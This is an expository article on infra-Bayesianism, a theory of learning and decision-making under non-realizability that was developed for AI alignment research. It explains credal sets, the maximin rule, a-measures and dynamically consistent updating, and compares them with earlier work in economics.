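# Infra-Bayesianism as an approach to AI alignment: its claims, its results and its reception

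## The problem infra-Bayesianism was built to solve

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complex for them to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, launched it in 2020 with a series of articles on the forum LessWrong. Kosoy researches AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals that people want it to have. In standard Bayesian decision theory, an agent holds a single probability distribution over what may happen. Infra-Bayesianism replaces it with a set of distributions, and the agent judges each plan by the worst expected result that the set allows. The reasons for this change come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting in an unknown environment.

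### How a Bayesian agent learns

The founders of infra-Bayesianism now recommend Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) over their own articles as an introduction. In *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), Gelb illustrates reinforcement learning with a bird and three levers. The bird steps on a lever (an action), and then either seeds fall out or nothing happens (an observation). A hidden mechanism delivers the seeds with a fixed probability for each lever. Formally, an environment is a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy is a function that takes the history and returns a probability distribution over the next action. Together, an environment and a policy determine the probability of every history, and therefore the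 agent's expected reward.

Because the agent may act forever, the theory discounts later rewards. A reward at step *t* has weight (1 − γ)γ^*t*, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is, and the more time it can spend learning which environment it is in without losing much total discounted reward.

A Bayesian agent handles uncertainty with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it can consider, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability before any evidence. It then updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the bird considers only two hypotheses about a lever, that it yields seeds three times in four or one time in four, and starts with even odds. Seeds are three times as probable under the first hypothesis, so getting them once moves the odds to 3:1 in its favor, and getting them again moves the odds to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. The Bayes-optimal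 policy is the one with the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior. A bird following it weighs the seeds a lever yields now against what it could learn by trying another.

Regret measures how well such an agent does. It is the gap between the reward that a benchmark policy would have earned and the reward that the agent earned, and the usual benchmark is the best policy for the true environment:

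Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, μ) − *V*(π, μ)

where *V*(π, μ) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment μ. A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, drives the regret to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. Gelb proves a reassuring result about Bayesian agents. If a countable class is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it, whatever the prior, so long as every hypothesis in the class starts with a probability above zero. The reason is simple enough: the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret, and an environment that carries a fixed share of the prior cannot keep a large regret while the average goes to zero.

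Some classes of environments are not learnable at all. Gelb takes an example from Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI, in which an agent goes to heaven for ever if it first goes left and to hell for ever if it first goes right. If the class also contains an environment with the directions swapped, an agent that goes left with probability *p* has a regret of 1 − *p* in the original environment and *p* in the swapped one. Its regret is therefore at least a half in one of the two, however patient it is. Hell is a trap, a state whose harm the agent cannot undo and so cannot safely learn about by trying. The real world has many traps, such as death, but most theorems about reinforcement learning assume that there are none. Infra-Bayesianism was built to address a different problem, and David Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), considers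 traps a large open problem for both infra-Bayesian and classical theory.

### When every hypothesis is false

The theorem about Bayes-optimal policies covers only environments in the hypothesis class. Learning theorists call the assumption that the true environment is in this class realizability, and they call a setting where it fails non-realizable. The classical guarantees about prediction rest on the same assumption. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions shows that an agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities along the path its own policy takes, if its prior gave the truth positive probability. Broadening the prior cannot guarantee this condition, because a Bayesian agent cannot include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* argues without reference to AI.

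A false hypothesis class does more harm in some cases than in others. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, all biases being equally probable. Its forecast follows Laplace's rule of succession: after *h* heads in *n* flips, the next flip is heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2. This misses the pattern, but no hypothesis in the agent's class predicts better. If the flips instead come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the forecast never settles. After seven flips, five of them heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are tails. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, and the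 next sixteen flips are heads.

An opponent can use such errors to take money from the same agent. In each round the agent may call the next flip, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong, or sit the round out. The opponent knows Laplace's rule and always sets the coin to the face the agent will not call. The agent calls heads (its habit when the odds look even) and sees tails, then calls tails and sees heads, and the pattern repeats. After 100 rounds it has seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and its belief about the coin's bias centres on 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. After 10,000 rounds the standard deviation is about 0.005, so the agent is nearly certain that the coin is fair and values each bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or five cents. By then it has lost $10,000, while sitting out every round would have lost nothing. The agent never learns from its losses because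 every hypothesis in its class treats the flips as independent of the calls, so only the counts of heads and tails affect the update.

Adding the hypothesis that the coin alternates does not solve the problem, because an opponent who can run the improved agent's algorithm can also set the coin against that agent's calls, which produces a new sequence. This sequence cannot be among the agent's hypotheses, because if it were, the agent would eventually have learned to predict it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 to argue against the idea of a universal inductive logic.

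A policy that does well throughout a very broad class of environments can still do badly outside it, even where nobody is trying to exploit it. Matolcsi gives counterexamples. In the simplest, one action is always better than the other, whatever the agent observes, and the hypothesis class contains only bandits, environments like the bird's levers in which each observation depends only on the latest action. The policy plays the worse action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the better action when the pattern first breaks. A long alternation is very improbable under any bandit, so the policy has almost no regret within the class. In an environment that always alternates, it plays the worse action forever. Widening the class to environments with finitely many hidden states, all reachable from one another, rules out this example, but a sequence that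 marks the square-free numbers can then replace the alternating one. Matolcsi concedes that the policy looks contrived and that a real training process might never produce it. His point is that proving low regret inside the class does not by itself guarantee anything outside it.

Being Bayes-optimal is a stronger condition than having low regret, and it helps somewhat. If the agent knows that its actions do not influence its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses leaves every finite sequence of observations possible, then a Bayes-optimal agent never plays an action that is worse whatever happens. Without that knowledge, it can still play such an action. Matolcsi describes an environment in which the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of large rewards for playing the worse action until some later date. The rewards never come, and a new promise appears. With a suitably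 odd prior, the Bayes-optimal agent acts on these promises again and again, for most of its life.

There are also positive results. Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a version of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours patterns with short descriptions. The method learns to predict the part of a sequence that follows a computable rule, even if the rest is uncomputable. She also notes a rich theory of non-realizable learning for tasks such as classification, where the learner aims for the best approximation in its hypothesis class. For reinforcement learning, in which actions change what the agent sees next, she finds only scattered results.

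### Why an agent cannot model its whole world

Kosoy claims that no hypothesis class available to an agent in the real world will contain the truth, however it is chosen. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, she gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model even of itself. The first is that an agent with a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite, which creates a paradox. The second is that a learning agent has to work with all of its hypotheses at once, so it takes more computation than any one of them and cannot be in its own hypothesis class. A world that contains the agent is even harder to compute, so it cannot be in the class either. In Kosoy's words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

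AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, shows that unlimited computing power does not remove the difficulty. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment. Each environment gets a prior weight of roughly 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so simpler environments start out more probable. AIXI updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. Kosoy presents this as a combination of Bayesian probability for learning, Occam's razor for building models, and expected utility for planning. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is uncomputable too, and neither agent's hypotheses include the other.

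Game theorists met the problem earlier, and Vanessa Kosoy traces its name, the grain-of-truth problem, to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment some positive probability, however small. This is hard to arrange when two players are learning about each other. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, then Alice's simulation contains a simulation of herself and never finishes. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein got around this by giving each agent access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Kosoy cautions that many different reflective oracles exist and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if they had been designed together. Diffractor and Kosoy conclude in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism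 Sequence* (2020) that the realizable setting is usually only a toy model for an AI acting in the open world.

A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner needs to be able to compute the truth. Suppose one hypothesis is that an unknown function returns the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph, and the other is that it returns the size of the largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a single graph of *n* points with every pair connected, for which the answer is *n* under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. A respondent accepted the example but denied that it generalizes, arguing that for realizability to hold in practice, a class of hypotheses would have to be specifiable by people who do not already know everything about the universe, feasible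 to learn, and broad enough to contain an exact description of that universe. That seems a fair answer for open-ended agents, though it is only a plausible argument and has not been proved.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism takes its remedy from an older literature in economics and statistics. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds, now called Knightian uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow".

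No single probability distribution fits both choices. To prefer red to black is to treat red as more probable than black. To prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" is to treat black as more probable than red, since yellow counts equally on both sides. The pattern makes sense, however, for somebody who declines to put a number on black. Such a person's belief is a set of distributions, in which red has probability 1/3, black has any probability *b* between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − *b*. This is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one imprecise belief. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.)

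| Bet that pays $100 | Probability of winning | Worst expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

The maximin rule tells the agent to choose the policy whose worst expected reward over the credal set is highest. In the urn example, the agent chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in "Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior" (1989). They weakened the standard expected-utility axiom on mixing options so that it applies only to mixing with a sure outcome, and they added an axiom that hedging between two equally good options never hurts. Anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if by the maximin rule over some closed convex set of distributions. Peter Walley's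 *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) derives such sets from betting prices. A Bayesian has one fair price for a ticket that pays $100 on black. In Walley's theory, an agent's highest buying price and lowest selling price may differ, and for the urn they are $0 and about $67.

Gelb shows what the maximin rule does against an opponent who predicts the agent. Omega, a powerful predictor, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. The four combinations of true answers are equally likely. Bob can decline to bet on his answer, or bet and, as above, win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. He is a Bayesian with one joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever that distribution is, it gives either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 1/2 of being correct, so he expects to gain at least five cents and he bets. But Omega knows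 the true answers and how Bob will reply to each question, and it asks him a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would have answered both questions correctly, which happens one time in four. His true expectation is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, keeps the belief that the four combinations are equally probable but assumes nothing about how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains every joint distribution consistent with that belief, including the one in which Omega always asks the question she would get wrong. Her worst expected result is −$0.475 if she bets on both questions, −$0.50 if she is willing to bet on only one, and zero if she declines, so she declines. If Omega turns out to choose at random, she will have passed up five cents a round.

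Filan asked Kosoy whether a Bayesian could get the same protection by averaging over the whole set. She answered with the hypothesis that every other bit in an infinite sequence is 0, with nothing assumed about the bits in between. The credal set of all distributions that make every other bit 0 expresses this exactly. Averaging over the set gives a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the bits in between, even though those bits may be uncomputable and the agent has no way to forecast them. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn and exploit the regular part of the sequence without committing to probabilities for the rest. Kosoy acknowledged that the approach draws on the older literature, and described its main novelty as connecting imprecise probability to reinforcement learning. Credal sets lack a satisfactory update rule, so the 2020 framework generalizes them to infradistributions.

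### The argument for relevance to alignment

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism as part of her learning-theoretic agenda, which she first set out in 2018 and restated in 2023. The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Four premises lead from AI alignment to the problem of non-realizability.

1. Real AI systems of the dangerous kind approximate ideal agents. The systems that concern Kosoy build sophisticated models of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. The systems that she hopes will protect people from them would have to do the same. An ideal agent does this as well as it can be done, and so a theory of ideal agents describes, approximately, what the real ones do. Kosoy compares the theory's use to that of thermodynamics for an engineer, who designs better engines for having concepts such as heat and entropy even where no exact calculation is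 possible.

2. A theory of ideal agents makes it possible to state what alignment means. In an interview with Will Petillo in December 2023 Kosoy argued that the broadest generality is the right level at which to define an "aligned" system. The theory should also cover humans, because an AI that is to learn a person's values needs an account of what it is for a person to have them.

3. With alignment defined, researchers can prove guarantees for an alignment method. Kosoy's model is cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure does not protect a user whose password is a birthday, but it reduces the question of security to whether the assumptions of the proof hold. She holds that experiments cannot replace such a theory, since without one it is hard to know whether results carry over to new domains, scales and algorithms.

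4. Non-realizability blocks the existing theory. The guarantees of Bayesian reinforcement learning require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. Gelb lists situations that matter for alignment in which it cannot be: an AI in the physical world, an AI whose own hardware and code are part of its environment, an AI that modifies itself or builds a successor, and an AI among other agents who model it in return.

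If the premises hold, proving an alignment method sound requires a theory of reinforcement learning that works without realizability. A critical review in 2023 disputed several of the premises. Kosoy also gives a more general argument for working on any open basic question about agency. A future AI that lacks the feature researchers do not understand is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has the feature without anyone knowing why or how is probably misaligned, since alignment is a small target.

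Non-realizability is one of several problems on the agenda's list. Kosoy also names limits on computation, traps, goals about things the agent never observes, and the special place that AIXI-like agents give themselves in their picture of the universe. Infra-Bayesianism is one of her candidate solutions to non-realizability, along with simplicity priors and regret bounds that grow with the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. She singles out infra-Bayesianism because it offers a way to handle environments that predict the agent's choices and a theory of agents without a privileged place in the physical world, neither of which she saw how to get from the alternatives.

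## The 2020 framework: sets of beliefs, worst-case choice and a new way to update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the Bayesian prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis can now be a set of distributions, which is much harder to update than a single distribution. Diffractor and Kosoy solved this problem in 2020, in a notation they have since called obsolete. Credal sets are enough to explain how the agent chooses, but not how it learns. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which they recommend as an introduction, mostly uses credal sets and covers more general objects only in its fifth and last part.

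### Hypotheses, priors and the value of a policy

When a hypothesis is a credal set Ψ, the maximin rule ranks each option by its lowest expected reward, which is the option's value under Ψ:

*E*_Ψ[*f*] = min over μ in Ψ of *E*_μ[*f*]

Here *f* gives the reward, from 0 to 1, for each possible outcome. In a simple bet, each option has its own *f*. For an agent that acts over time, *f* stays the same and the policy affects which histories are likely, so each policy has its own set of distributions over histories.

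Diffractor and Kosoy represent a hypothesis as a belief function, which sends each policy to a set of distributions over histories. They started by defining a hypothesis as a set of environments, but found that different sets can amount to the same hypothesis. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the set contains one environment that always returns outcome 0 and one that always returns outcome 1. Adding an environment that returns 0 after action 0 and 1 after action 1 makes no difference, because whichever action the agent takes, the added environment behaves exactly like one of the others. Belief functions remove this duplication, and they can also describe environments that react to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem.

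An agent usually has several hypotheses, and it gives them ordinary prior probabilities *w*₁, *w*₂, … The value of an option is the weighted average of its worst-case expected values under each hypothesis, *w*₁*E*_Ψ₁[*f*] + *w*₂*E*_Ψ₂[*f*] + … Take Ellsberg's urn again, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose one hypothesis leaves the number of black balls open and a second puts it at 40. A $100 bet on black is worth nothing under the first hypothesis and $44 under the second, while a bet on red is worth $33 under both. An agent that gives the hypotheses equal weight values the bet on black at $22 and prefers red. If it instead gives the second hypothesis a weight of 0.8, the bet on black is worth about $36 and the agent takes it.

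The framework has two ways of combining possibilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls them classical and Knightian mixtures. A classical mixture averages the possibilities with fixed weights. A Knightian mixture pools them without weights, and the agent evaluates its choices by the worst case in the pool. The two kinds of mixture can be nested inside each other, and ordinary Bayesian belief is the case where every hypothesis contains a single distribution. The 2020 articles call whatever selects the worst distribution "Murphy". Murphy can choose any distribution within each hypothesis but cannot change the weights between hypotheses.

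### Why updating each distribution separately fails

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. But an agent that updates this way can abandon a plan that was right by its own standard when it made it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and an unknown condition *s* is either good or bad. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.4 and a bet that yields 1 if *s* is good and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent has no choice and receives 1 if *s* is good and 0 otherwise. The agent's credal set consists of two distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, and their mixtures. Under μ₁, *s* is good with probability 0.2 after heads and 1 after tails. Under μ₂, the probabilities are 0.9 after heads and 0 after tails.

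| When the agent evaluates | Option after heads | Under μ₁ | Under μ₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | Bet | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Before the coin lands | Safe reward | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After heads, each distribution updated separately | Bet | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| After heads, each distribution updated separately | Safe reward | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Before the coin lands, the agent plans to bet. The bet is a hedge because it pays well after heads under μ₂, where tails would pay nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, separate updating removes the tails branch from the calculation. The agent then sees a bet that might succeed only one time in five, and takes the safe reward. It could have foreseen this before the toss, when it would have valued a device that forced it to bet at up to 0.25, the difference between the two worst cases.

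Dynamic consistency requires that if one continuation of a plan looks better than another from the start, it still looks better when the agent reaches the point where they diverge. Diffractor and Kosoy made this the first condition for an update rule on sets, and reported that they could find no good rule for sets of environments as such.

Separate updating also discards evidence about which distribution is more likely. Suppose one distribution in the set gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. A Bayesian with both as hypotheses would shift the odds by a factor of 50 in favor of the first. Separate updating keeps both in the set without recording this difference, so the second can still determine the worst case.

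### Carrying the other branches along

Both defects come from missing information, and the solution is to store it. An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor of at least zero, and *b* is a number of at least zero. Its value for a reward function *f* is

λ*E*_μ[*f*] + *b*

The factor λ represents the probability μ assigned to the observations so far, and the offset *b* represents the expected reward from branches that those observations have ruled out. An ordinary distribution μ is the a-measure with λ = 1 and *b* = 0.

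For the update, let *L* be a function that equals 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and let *g* give the reward on the branches that did not happen. Write μ(*h*) for the expectation of a function *h* under μ. Then each a-measure in the set changes as follows:

(λμ, *b*) → (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*))

The first component keeps only the part of the distribution that agrees with the observation, without scaling it back up. The second adds the expected reward from the discarded part. In the example, heads has probability 1/2 under both distributions, so each keeps half its weight. Under μ₁, the tails branch would have given a reward of 1 for certain, which adds 0.5 to *b*. Under μ₂, it would have given no reward, so *b* stays at zero. The bet is now worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under μ₁ and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 under μ₂. The safe reward is worth 0.7 under μ₁ and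 0.2 under μ₂. The worst case is therefore 0.45 for the bet and 0.2 for the safe reward, the same as before the toss, so the agent bets.

The agreement holds whatever the numbers. After this step, the value of *f* under an a-measure is λμ(*Lf*) + *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*) = λμ(*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*) + *b*. This equals the value, under the same a-measure beforehand, of receiving *f* on the observed branch and *g* elsewhere. Since this is true of every a-measure in the set, it is also true of the minimum, so the agent's ranking of its options cannot change.

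The agent then rescales the numbers, as a Bayesian does when it makes probabilities add up to 1. It finds the worst-case value of receiving 0 in every remaining history and the worst-case value of receiving 1 in every remaining history. It subtracts the lower value from all the offsets and divides everything by the difference, so that a constant 0 is again worth 0 and a constant 1 is worth 1. In the example, the two values are 0 and 0.5, so all the numbers double. The bet is worth 0.9 and the safe reward 0.4. Under μ₁ the offset is now 1, the most any option could be worth, so μ₁ can no longer give a lower value than μ₂. After seeing heads, the agent therefore decides as if μ₂ were true, though it has not concluded that μ₁ is false. The choice after heads matters most if μ₂ is true, because under μ₁ the tails branch already gave the plan as a whole good prospects.

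With a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The observation turns (μ, 0) into (μ*L*, *c*), where *c* = μ((1 − *L*)*g*). A constant reward of 0 is then worth *c*, and a constant reward of 1 is worth μ(*L*) + *c*, where μ(*L*) is the probability of the observation. Subtracting *c* and dividing by μ(*L*) leaves μ(*Lf*)/μ(*L*), the ordinary conditional expectation of *f*. The reward on the other branches drops out because it adds the same amount to every option. With several distributions, it adds a different amount under each distribution, which affects which one is the worst case.

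The scale factor λ works properly only with the offset. If the distributions that gave the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 are scaled without an offset, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The distribution that predicted the observation badly then becomes the worst case and determines the agent's choice. If the other branches would have yielded an average reward of 0.6 under both distributions, the offsets are 0.3 and 0.594. Every option is then worth between 0.594 and 0.604 under the poor predictor. These values differ so little that the agent's choice depends mainly on the distribution that predicted well.

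The drawback is that an infra-Bayesian agent, unlike a Bayesian, needs *g* to update its beliefs. It therefore needs both its reward function and an estimate of how it would have fared on branches it will never see. That estimate may be hard to compute in a complicated environment. Because the update depends on the reward function, two agents with the same credal set but different goals can hold different beliefs after the same observation.

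### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions, and it replaces the probability distribution throughout the theory. Its value for *f* is the lowest that any a-measure in the set gives. Credal sets are infradistributions in which λ = 1 and *b* = 0 for every member that can affect the minimum. As the example shows, updating a credal set generally produces an infradistribution that is not a credal set, so the theory needs the larger class.

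Most of the conditions ensure that each belief has only one representation. The set must be nonempty. It must also be closed and convex, so that it contains all its limit points and mixtures, because adding these never changes the worst case. For the same reason, it must include every point that could never be worse than one already present. These extra points can include measures with negative parts, as long as *b* is large enough to offset them. Such measures simplify the proofs, but the points that determine the minimum are all ordinary a-measures. Another condition prevents the value from jumping when *f* changes slightly, and the last is the scaling already described, which gives a constant 0 the value 0 and a constant 1 the value 1. Under these conditions, any two different infradistributions assign different values to at least one reward function.

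A theorem in the 2020 articles gives a second description, which leaves out sets altogether. An infradistribution is equivalent to a rule that assigns a value to each reward function and has four properties:

- It gives 0 to the constant 0 and 1 to the constant 1.
- It never gives a lower value to a function that pays at least as much everywhere.
- It is continuous, in a suitably uniform sense.
- It is concave, which means that a mixture of two reward functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values.

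An ordinary probability distribution is the special case where the last property holds with equality. Equality fails for Ellsberg's urn, where a ticket that pays $100 on black has a worst-case value of zero, and so does one that pays $100 on yellow, but half of each pays $50 whenever the ball is not red, which is worth about $33. The theorem is useful because many constructions in probability theory, such as products and conditional distributions, have direct counterparts among concave rules and are easier to handle there.

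A credal set represents the belief that the true distribution is somewhere inside it. The meaning of an infradistribution is less obvious. One reader asked Kosoy what fact could make a more general set of a-measures correct. She answered that with a credal set, the agent has a guaranteed lower bound on its expected reward if the true distribution is in the set, and no guarantee otherwise. With a general infradistribution, the lower bound varies with the true distribution, much as membership of a fuzzy set comes in degrees. This reading is coherent, but it makes the theory somewhat less about beliefs and more about what a policy can guarantee.

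The agent also updates its prior over hypotheses, much as in Bayes' rule. It updates each hypothesis by the method above, then multiplies that hypothesis's prior weight by a factor and rescales the weights. In Bayes' rule, the factor is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observation. Here it is the worst-case value, under the hypothesis, of receiving 1 on the observed branch and *g* elsewhere, minus the worst-case value of receiving 0 on the observed branch and *g* elsewhere.

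Suppose a hypothesis puts the probability of heads anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin lands heads. If the reward for tails would have been 0, the factor is 0.2, the lowest probability of heads in the set. If the reward for tails would have been 1, the factor is 0.8, because a reward of 1 on heads makes the bet worth 1 for certain, while a reward of 0 on heads makes it worth 0.2 in the worst case. A hypothesis that the coin is fair has a factor of 0.5 in both cases. The factor measures how much is at stake for the agent in the observed branch, and it equals the probability of the observation when the hypothesis is precise. If a hypothesis implies that the agent's reward is now settled whatever happens next, its factor is zero and it is eliminated. If every hypothesis has a factor of zero, the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is undefined after an event of probability zero.

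### Earlier rules for sets of priors

Economists and statisticians had been updating sets of distributions for decades. One common method, full Bayesian updating, updates each distribution separately, which is the approach that failed in the coin example. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives this method from axioms about preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, studied maximum-likelihood rules, under which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. These rules use evidence that full Bayesian updating ignores. But they do not help in the coin example, because both distributions gave heads a probability of 1/2, so the agent keeps both and abandons its plan as before.

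*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows how general the difficulty is with a version of Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The agent learns whether the ball drawn is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red. In one game a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 whatever the bet. The agent puts the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. When yellow pays nothing, it plans to bet on black, which has a probability of 1/3, because the probability of red could be as low as 1/4. When yellow pays 1, it plans to bet on red, because it would then win on red or yellow, which have a combined probability of exactly 2/3. If it bet on black, it would win on black or yellow, whose combined probability could be as low as 7/12.

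Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of black is between 4/9 and 4/7, and the probability of red is between 3/7 and 5/9. Black's lowest probability is higher than red's, so the agent bets on black in both versions and breaks its plan in the version where yellow pays 1. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, the agent keeps only the distribution with the most red balls. Red is then more probable than black, so the agent bets on red in both versions and breaks its plan in the version where yellow pays nothing.

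Hanany and Klibanoff solved this by applying Bayes' rule to a subset of the distributions, chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. In their example, the updated probability of black may range from 1/2 to 4/7 when yellow pays nothing, and from 4/9 to 1/2 when yellow pays 1. They describe their rules as the first to reconcile typical choices in Ellsberg's problems with dynamic consistency for every event with positive probability under all the distributions. Dynamically consistent updating for maximin agents therefore existed 13 years before infra-Bayesianism.

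The infra-Bayesian rule leads to the same choices, but it keeps every distribution and records the expected payoff from the ruled-out yellow branch in the offset *b*. Before rescaling, the bets are worth 1/3 and 1/4 when yellow pays nothing, because all the offsets are zero. When yellow pays 1, each offset equals the probability of yellow under that distribution, and the bets are worth 7/12 and 2/3. These are the same values the agent used to make its plans.

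In Hanany and Klibanoff's framework, the distributions to update can depend on the whole menu of options. They show this by adding a third option that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red. The new option changes none of the original choices, but it changes which distributions the agent may keep. The infra-Bayesian update depends on the observation and on the reward from the branches that the observation rules out, and does not need the menu. It also preserves the agent's ranking of all continuations, while Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan stay optimal among the feasible options that agree with it on those branches. They found that many stronger requirements cannot be met if the updated preferences must again follow the maximin rule over a set of probability distributions. Diffractor and Kosoy drop that restriction by letting an updated belief be any infradistribution.

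Economists had already tried defining preferences after an event by fixing some payoff for the case where the event does not occur. Wang (2003) reports a result that Gilboa and Schmeidler proved about this approach in a related theory, where beliefs are probabilities that need not be additive. If the updated preferences must belong to the same theory, the fixed payoff has to be the highest or the lowest possible one. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the actual payoff for that case, because the class of infradistributions is large enough to contain the result. Hanany and Klibanoff credit the economist Mark Machina with the idea that a consistent agent has to take account of the branches that did not occur. Machina argued in 1989 that once an agent departs from expected utility, its updated preferences must depend on more than the event observed.

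Diffractor and Kosoy said that they came to sets of distributions independently and found the earlier literature afterwards. Besides the connection to reinforcement learning, they claimed one main innovation, the extra data in a-measures that make a consistent update possible. Comparison with the economists' work supports only a narrow version of this claim, because consistent updating was not new. The framework does add to the rules discussed here a class of beliefs that is closed under a consistent update, with a counterpart to Bayes' rule for priors over hypotheses. No single rule has become standard in economics either. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes that an agent keep the conditional beliefs it is most confident in, a rule that includes full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases.

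The connection to reinforcement learning also has a precedent in work on robust Markov decision processes, which from 2005 onwards gave agents a set of possible transition probabilities and looked for the policy with the best worst case. Aryal and colleagues say the two approaches differ in how they represent uncertainty. A robust model usually assumes that some of the environment's parameters are unknown and that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy, while an infra-Bayesian agent updates sets of a-measures and can represent environments that respond to its policy.

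### Whether the agent should keep to its plan

Some readers of the 2020 articles doubted that dynamic consistency was worth such a complicated formalism. Diffractor and Kosoy had motivated it with an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an average of 0.5, whereas naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25.

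A commenter changed one number, so that saying "heads" after heads in the second environment would earn 0.1. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan in advance. But an agent that has seen heads and considers only what can still happen is guaranteed at least 0.1 if it says "heads", and may get nothing if it says "tails". The commenter thought the agent should then say "heads", and saw no reason for it to follow a plan made when tails was still possible.

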